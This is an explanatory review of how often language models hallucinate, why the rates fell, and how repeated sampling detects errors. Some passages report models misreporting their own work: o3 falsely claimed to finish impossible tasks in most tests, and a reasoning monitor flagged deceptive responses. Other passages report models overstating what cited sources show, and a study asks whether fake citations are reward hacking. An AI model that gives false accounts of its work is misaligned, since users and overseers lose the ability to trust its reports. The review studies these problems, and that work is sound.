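All five fall between the best model of 2024 and the commercial average of that year, so commercial models have not clearly improved in about two years. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did much better than the open-source models of 2024 and is now level with the commercial ones. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still be as bad as before.

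The comparison with 2024 may even make the newer models look better than they should. In the first versions of his paper, Churilov checked names against the lists of existing packages that Spracklen and colleagues had released, and found rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. In November 2026 he replaced those figures after checking each name on the live registries, by two methods and in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it. He also excluded names that were correct in context. For example, a Python programmer installs scikit-learn but writes "import sklearn" in the code, and the earlier method could misclassify "sklearn" as an invented package. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Nobody has applied them to the 2024 results, which probably contain some of the same false positives. Under the earlier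 method, the newer models' rates are around the 2024 average for commercial models or slightly above it.

This was not a test of the strongest models available. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are small models, and Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort to save money. He ran both Claude models without extended thinking. He dates the release of all five models to between October 2025 and March 2026, but Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro by mid-2025. It is also unclear which DeepSeek model answered, because some responses carried the label of a newer version. A larger model at high effort might do better, though size alone doesn't seem to help, since Haiku had a lower rate than the larger Sonnet.

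Refusals affect this test the same way abstentions affect AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented names among its package mentions but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name, because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Among its responses that contained code, about 3.1% had an invented name, compared with 2.4% for Haiku.

The rate also varied with the prompts. Across the five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% on the two sets that a model had written. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. But Churilov did not test coding agents, which can correct themselves when a package fails to install, so the rate in finished software may be lower than in a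 first draft.

### Summaries of supplied documents

Closed-book tests and tests of package names both depend on a model's recall, but a summarisation test supplies all the facts. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has run a leaderboard of summarisation errors since 2023. It gives each model an article and tells it to write a summary no more than a fifth as long, using only information in the article and drawing no inferences. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, and Vectara reports separately how many the model did summarise.

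By 2025 the best models were hard to tell apart on the original set of 1,000 articles. Two roundups quoted on the claim-checking site Lenz put the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%. Vectara therefore replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). About half are complex texts, such as a manual explaining how a processor's pins determine the way it starts up.

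Rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Vectara had changed the articles and adjusted the prompt, so the increase does not mean that models had become worse. The very low rates on the old leaderboard were partly a result of its short, easy articles. Within the new set, models also made more errors on longer and more complex texts.

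The strongest reasoning models did surprisingly badly on a task that needs no outside knowledge. They may be adding conclusions or background of their own, which the prompt forbids and the test counts as hallucinations even when they are true. Longer summaries could also raise the rate, because it is measured per summary and not per claim. Developers were reporting large falls in hallucination on other tasks for these same models.

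The detector is another source of doubt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers who worked at Vectara, describes a newer method called FaithJudge. It gives the grading model examples of hallucinations that people have already marked in other models' summaries of the same article. FaithJudge agreed with human judgments notably more often than existing automated methods did, so a leaderboard that used it could rank the models differently. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Vectara keeps the articles private and the free version of its detector may perform differently from the one it uses, as DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* notes.

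The best models on this leaderboard show signs of progress. Stanford HAI's AI Index gives rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the 15 best models in 2026. Those rates are too high to come from the old articles, on which several models had been below 1%. If they come from the new ones, the best rate has fallen from 3.3% to 1.8%. But the most faithful summariser at the launch was a small model, so the top of this leaderboard is a poor guide to the flagship models that get most of the publicity.

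### Invented references

The fall has been clearest for made-up academic references, once the best-known kind of hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave recent models the same prompt and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up citations, though some other models still made them up. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, interprets the results as showing that the leading models' rate of made-up citations is at or close to zero.

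This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou, both at Stanford, retested. They repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to how the effect changed with release date. They compared the trend's value at the end of September 2026 with the originally reported effect, and called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of that effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger.

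A problem labeled "expired" may still occur. Invented references could have counted as expired after falling from 55% to a fifth of that rate, or 11%, which would leave about one citation in nine fabricated. The direct results for the newest models are better evidence than the label. The trend also includes small and open-weight models, not only the leading ones, so it describes models in general better than any single model.

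Invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects had become less common but had not disappeared. This is compatible with Churilov's results. Most of the improvement he found was in open-weight models, so a panel that includes them would show fewer hallucinations even if commercial models had not improved.

Results for web links are less encouraging. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that models and research agents gave as sources. Ten systems produced 53,090 addresses on one set of tasks, and three produced 168,021 on another set covering 32 academic fields. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and had probably never existed.

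Part of the difference is timing, since Rao and colleagues published in April 2026 and the models that did well in the Stanford study are newer. The task may also matter, because one wrong character can break the address of a real work, while a reader can still find a paper from a slightly garbled title. The archive also misses some pages that exist, so the true share of invented addresses may be lower.

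Subject matter also affects the rate of invented references. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT, well before the newest models, invented only 0.6% of its references for questions on scientific topics with a broad consensus. A low rate on well-known topics is therefore weak evidence about obscure ones, where a model's training data includes fewer of the papers it might cite.

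### Real sources and missing facts

A model can cite a real paper that doesn't support its claim. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied when it had to give a judgment, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Those answers tended to make the questions sound partly studied and to overstate what related papers had established.

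All six leading systems in the study had a gap of this kind, from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a comparison of 22 models given the same papers, the more capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers. The problem occurred mainly when the papers did not answer the question. When Zyskind supplied papers that did, the models reported this correctly in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

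These overstatements differ from the errors that AA-Omniscience counts, because the model does not lack knowledge. When Zyskind had the models compare the overstated claims with the full text of the papers in a separate step, they recognised most of the mistakes. A test that only checks whether references exist would miss all of them. The study is small and covers only one type of task, but anyone who uses a model to survey a field will ask it for much the same thing.

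Models still make things up when a prompt asks for details they have no way of knowing. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examines a diary-like autobiography that a language model wrote about a real person in 2025. It repeated the task with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, giving them the original instructions, sample entries and one quotation for each day, but no record of what the person had done. Each model wrote 60 days, and every day contained material that failed verification, as in 2025. This 100% rate is not an estimate of how often these models fabricate in general, because the test covered only one person's life and the instructions practically required invention. Still, the models could have declined or left out the details, and neither did so reliably enough to produce a single day without such material. Similarly, GPT-5.2 tended to describe missing images when the prompt demanded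 a fixed format.

Wrong answers to hard factual questions and invented academic references fell the most. Wrong answers fell mostly because models could answer more of the questions correctly. Some models, such as Gemini 4, now rarely guess, but others that can answer as many questions correctly, or more, still guess often. Open-weight models now invent package names less often, while commercial models show no clear change. On Vectara's newer set of articles, the detector flagged more than a tenth of the summaries by several leading models of late 2025. In Zyskind's tests, even models that could identify a research question as unstudied often didn't state this plainly, and they overstated what related papers had established. Users of newer models therefore have less reason to worry that a cited paper doesn't exist, but they still need to check what it found.

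## Why the rates fell

A model can make fewer false statements by knowing more, by guessing less when it doesn't know, by looking things up, or by catching its own mistakes while it reasons. Developers publish little about training, so most evidence about which of these mattered comes from comparing one model with its successor. For OpenAI's models of August 2025, the best-supported explanation is that they guessed less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offers a theory of why earlier models guessed so much.

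### Errors that begin in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and his co-authors ask what errors would remain if that text contained no falsehoods at all. They start from a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this. Let *E* be the number of possible false statements and *V* the number of valid ones. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and as invalid otherwise. Then test this classifier on a mix in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. The theorem is:

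share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share the classifier gets wrong) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

The factor of two comes from how the test mixes its statements. The classifier accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, but the test draws it with probability 1/(2*E*). So each accepted falsehood adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The classifier can also reject true statements. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the training data does, but the true ones can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

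If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model guesses wrongly 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

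For facts that follow no pattern, the theory's rule of thumb is that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that has appeared only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model will never have seen roughly 20% of the birthdays people ask about, and a calibrated model will guess at them. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the 20% to about 18% with a hundred million training examples and to about 8% with one million. The rule is therefore a good guide only for large training sets.

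This fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text. It fits academic references less well. Models were long notorious for inventing references, even though publications are usually mentioned many times on web pages and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models store information, since a neural network records titles less reliably than a database does.

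*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala also had no notion of truth beyond what the training distribution contains. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theory avoids this by letting any set of statements count as errors, including the set of false statements.

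Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product, because the bound applies to calibrated models. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts text very poorly. Later training can move a model toward this behavior.

### Right-or-wrong scoring and the threshold rule

After pretraining, developers train a model further on human ratings or automatic scores. This post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and his co-authors argue that it often fails to because most tests score only accuracy, which rewards guessing. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined, including the programming test SWE-bench, scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations, while "I don't know" might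 get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. The test designer first chooses the confidence *t* that an answer should require, and then sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One that is 70% confident should decline, because answering would cost it 0.2 points. At exactly 75%, answering and declining are worth the same. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

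Penalties of this sort are common in human exams and in earlier research on hallucination. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, in the main tests of ability as well as in specialised hallucination tests. Without a stated penalty, a question doesn't specify how cautious a model's answer should be. Kalai and colleagues note that making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity.

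Current models respond to stated penalties for wrong answers, but not nearly enough. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring stated. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The result was more extreme in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), where leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong, and rarely abstained even with a penalty of 100 points.

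### How much of the fall was abstention

OpenAI's SimpleQA results, from tests without web access, show how much of the fall in wrong answers came from models declining to answer. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
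| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |

From o4-mini to the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, wrong answers fell by 49 percentage points and abstentions rose by 51. The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, so it looks slightly worse on accuracy alone. With one point off for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

gpt-5-thinking-mini was also fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. If o4-mini had declined the same share at random, it would have been right on about 12% of all questions and wrong on 36%. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. It still guessed too often for a test with a 50% threshold, since fewer than half of its attempts were right.

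A rerun by Kalai and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (the API name for gpt-5-thinking-mini), first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
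| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was wrong almost as often as its predecessor, so nearly all of its lower error rate in ordinary use came from declining to answer. Only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were right. Declining to answer prevented 56 wrong answers per hundred questions and about six right ones.

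Abstention also explains most of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3, but that improvement was only six points. gpt-5-thinking answered far more questions correctly than the small model but declined to answer much less often.

A small model can therefore be cautious, and in one respect caution may be easier for it. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on made-up species names, with instructions to answer "NA" if they did not know the species. The small gpt-5-nano did best, rejecting 99.5% of the names, compared with 97.5% for gpt-5. But another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, came last with 8%, so size alone does not explain the difference.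 Every name was fake, so the test also did not penalize excessive caution.

### What knowledge, search and reasoning added

Greater knowledge explains little of the fall between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, because their SimpleQA accuracy differed by one point. It explains much more over the longer period from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, when most of the fall in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience came from answering more questions correctly.

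Turning browsing on cut the share of false claims in biographies by about three quarters for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Since o3 could already browse, web access cannot explain why gpt-5-thinking did better. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to browse more effectively, but if that had been the main improvement on biographies, the gap between the two models should be wider with browsing on. The gap was about the same, as gpt-5-thinking made 82% fewer false claims than o3 with browsing and 85% fewer without. GPT-5.2 may be different, since it improved on GPT-5.1 much more with search on than with search off, which suggests that it made better use of its sources.

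Reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer from what it already has, but it can't supply a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It reads text in fragments, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

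Reasoning models can also hallucinate more. Without browsing, o3 made far more false claims in biographies than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites research on a "Hallucination Tax", in which reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, makes them invent missing conditions to complete an answer. One would expect this if that training rewards only finished answers.

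### Training against false reports

OpenAI gives few details of how it reduced factual errors, but it describes how it trained gpt-5-thinking to stop making false claims about its own work. It set the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that were too large or needed a network connection or hardware the model did not have. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. It also removed essential material from users' requests, such as the image a question was about.

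In the same kinds of tests, the rate of false reports fell from 87% with o3 to 9% with gpt-5-thinking when images were missing, from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 47% to 17% in coding. Gpt-5-thinking did better on 10 of the 11 types of coding obstacle. In a sample representative of real traffic, a monitor that reads the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI estimates that 81% of the monitor's flags are correct and that it catches 84% of deceptive responses.

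These tests closely resemble the training, so the largest falls may partly reflect practice on the same kind of problem. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are unanswerable or rest on false premises. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, up from 44% for o3. The improvement on missing images disappeared in GPT-5.2 when the prompt demanded a strict format.

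### Training models to abstain

Academic researchers have tested more directly whether changing the reward changes how often a model guesses. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both score −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either one. Under a three-way reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the abstention scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If the group instead contains one abstention and one right answer, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. The three-way reward therefore encourages the model to answer the questions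 it can get right and decline the others.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. "Documents" means the model also received retrieved text.

| | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
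| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers but almost stopped the model from declining to answer. The three-way reward gave six to eight points less accuracy but cut wrong answers by more than half. Before training, giving this model documents helped it get more questions right, but it also declined fewer, and its share of wrong answers rose by a point. In another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, documents reduced errors from 61% to 47%.

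Deciding how much to reward caution is difficult. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers each did best when the test penalty was close to their training penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. A developer that trains with one fixed penalty therefore sets one level of caution for every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses this by training a single model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, the behaviour that stated penalties are meant to test.

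A model can also end up refusing nearly everything if the reward for declining is too large. For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets this reward separately for each question. The researchers first estimate the probability *p* that the agent will answer correctly, then set the basic reward for declining at 1 − *p*. An attempt earns *p* on average, so answering earns more than declining when *p* is above 50%. The researchers reduce the reward for declining if the agent starts to refuse too often.

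*Abstain-R1* reports that a model with only 3 billion parameters learned through this kind of training to decline unanswerable questions better than larger models without it. Most of these studies used small models, so they show that the method works but not that it caused the fall in hallucination rates in commercial models, including OpenAI's.

### The cost in right answers

A model that declines to answer more often will also withhold some right answers. Kalai and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA by having each model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from their scores.

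| | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two wrong answers for each right one it lost, and GPT-5 about four. Most people looking up a fact that matters would accept that trade, but every model's accuracy fell, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave such a check out. Kalai and colleagues found that when the question stated the scoring, the check improved scores at every penalty above zero. Scores also improved at zero, but there they had replaced the check with a step that picks the better of the two answers, so that result does not show that a model can abstain without losing right answers.

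In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing objects that users would leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. The article calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the theory's analysis of training data. But the figure in that analysis is 20%, and it comes from an invented example about birthdays, not from what people ask ChatGPT. SimpleQA doesn't represent ordinary ChatGPT use well either, because its questions are unusually obscure and the test allows no search. Still, the commercial worry is reasonable, because users notice at once when a model declines to answer but may never notice a wrong answer.

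### Whether scoring is the main cause

The scoring explanation has had less direct testing than the pretraining theory. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that post-training rewards models for inventing references. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. The average rate of invented citations across the questions rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

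One would expect that pattern if training had rewarded answers that merely look well sourced. Some of Naboulsi's questions had a real but obscure source, and others had no correct source. A model that lacks the knowledge should do about equally badly on both kinds, while one that has learned to invent references for reward should respond differently to each. Naboulsi predicted in a preregistration that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Post-trained models may instead invent references because they have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to give sources. Naboulsi concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

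Wei and colleagues changed the reward for short factual answers, but not for citations. Their results are good evidence that rewarding answers only as right or wrong during training makes a model guess. Kalai and his co-authors claim more broadly that public tests lead developers to choose such rewards and to prefer models that guess. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Leaderboards also have limited influence, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

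## Asking the same model several times

People who cannot retrain a model can still run it several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues ran each model twice and had it decline to answer when the two answers were inconsistent. With more runs, one can also take a vote or measure how widely the answers vary. Each instance answers without seeing what the others wrote. Comparing the answers catches many errors, but mainly those that change from run to run.

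### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed majority voting under the name self-consistency. They designed it for questions that a model answers by writing out its reasoning:

1. Give the model the question, preceded by a few worked examples that show the reasoning as well as the answer.
2. Sample many responses. The main experiments used 40.
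3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and take the answer that occurs most often.

A setting called temperature affects how much the responses differ. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, which researchers call greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the model more likely to pick less probable words.

In one test question, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The greedy response subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles. Two sampled responses both gave 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Several lines of reasoning can lead to the right number, while faulty ones are less likely to end at the same wrong number.

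The table shows the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time.

| | Greedy answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| Closed-book yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Closed-book questions linking facts (HotpotQA) | 28.9% | 33.8% |

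Voting helped most with calculation. It added only four or five points on the closed-book questions, which are closest to the hallucination tests described so far. This is probably because a model can calculate a distance in many ways but has few ways to work out a fact it has not learned.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses to which the model assigned higher probabilities. This scored 74.1% on the school maths problems, about the same as a plain vote, because the model had assigned nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong responses. Voting helped more when the responses varied in their reasoning. For another model, LaMDA-137B, a vote over 40 greedy answers, with the worked examples reshuffled each time, raised the score on these problems only from 17.1% to 19.2%. A vote over 40 sampled responses raised it to 27.7%.

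Voting multiplies the compute needed for an answer by the number of runs. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten runs, which gives most of the benefit.

### Why a vote helps and where it stops

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. On 80 of them, each instance has a 90% chance of being right. On ten harder questions the chance is 60%, and on the last ten it is 10%, perhaps because the model learned something false. The table gives the expected number of errors.

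| | One instance | Vote of five | Vote of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, 90% chance | 8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10 questions, 60% chance | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 questions, 10% chance | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| **All 100** | **21** | **about 14** | **10** |

A vote of five goes wrong only if at least three instances do. On a question where each has a 10% chance of error, this happens less than 1% of the time:

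10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Multiplying that by 80 questions gives 0.7 errors. The same calculation gives 9.9 errors for the last ten questions, because three or more instances almost always pick the wrong answer on those.

As the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore removes occasional errors when that answer is right, but also removes occasional correct answers when it is wrong. On the last ten questions, a single instance would get one right on average, while a vote over many runs would get none.

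*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of voting.

That holds for tests like the school maths problems, but not in general. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of 30 questions and 40% of the time on each of 70 others, again with one competing wrong answer per question. One instance would get 55 right on average, while a vote among very many instances would get only 30.

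The assumption that there is only one wrong answer matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the right answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the errors are scattered. If the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each gets 10% and the right answer wins. If one wrong answer gets 40%, the right answer loses. Voting therefore works well against random errors but poorly when the model often repeats the same mistake.

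Unanimous answers are only a little more reliable than the vote as a whole. In the 100-question example, all five instances agree on about 54 questions and are wrong on six of them, an error rate of 11%, compared with 14% for the whole vote. Raising the number of runs to 15 doesn't help, because the instances then all agree on only about 19 questions and are still wrong on 11% of them. The error rate stays the same however many instances agree because the model repeats its answers just as reliably on the ten questions it usually gets wrong as on the 80 it usually gets right.

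Declining to answer whenever the five disagree would cut the wrong answers from 14 to 6. It would also withhold 46 of the vote's answers, 38 of them correct.

### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Voting requires answers that can be matched, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, but two biographies of the same person almost never match word for word. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to such texts. The method samples 20 more passages from the same prompt and has a language model judge whether each one supports each sentence of the original passage. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence that 17 of the 20 passages support scores 0.15, while one that only two support scores 0.90 and is probably made up.

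The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand, finding 27% accurate. To test SelfCheckGPT, they ranked the sentences from most to least suspicious and measured precision, the share of flagged sentences that were false. AUC-PR averages precision as more of the list is flagged, until every false sentence is included. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100, while a random order would score 73 because 73% of the sentences were false.

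It scored 53.2 on a harder task, picking out the serious errors in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up, compared with 29.7 for a random order. Manakul and colleagues then replaced the sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This made no difference on the easier task (93.6) but raised the score on the harder one to 65.3. Comparing the model with itself therefore worked as well as using a reference when most of the text was false, but not when the errors were mixed with true statements.

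The yes-or-no version takes a lot of compute. A passage had eight sentences on average, so checking it against 20 samples took about 160 judgments. Four samples worked nearly as well: their scores had a 0.76 correlation with human ratings of whole passages, compared with 0.78 for 20. Another version uses much less compute because it skips the judgments and looks for words that rarely occur in the other samples. It scored 85.6 on the easier task.

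These figures would not carry over to recent models, which make far fewer errors. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones. In the GPT-3 passages, where 73% of sentences are false, about 96% of its flags would be correct. In gpt-5-thinking's biographies, written without browsing, 3.7% of claims are false. At that rate, about 24% of the flags would be correct, so a user would have to look up about four flagged sentences to find one error.

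### Semantic entropy

Short answers can also differ in wording but not in meaning. A method that compares words would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to compare them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. With *K* answers in total, the share of answers in group *k* is *p*ₖ, the size of the group divided by *K*. The semantic entropy is then:

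*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where the sum runs over all the groups. One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutation called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes says G12D. If eight of ten answers said G12C and two said G12D, the entropy would be −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, 0.69 if they split evenly, and 2.30 if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides the entropy by ln *K* so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

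The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put the year and the full date in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both were correct.

Farquhar and colleagues graded detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of question sets and models. The same calculation without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691, and a method that uses the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true averaged 0.698. The models were open ones from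 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Longer texts need extra steps, because one sample might describe a person's family and another their career, which would look like disagreement about the facts. For biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people, the researchers split each text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

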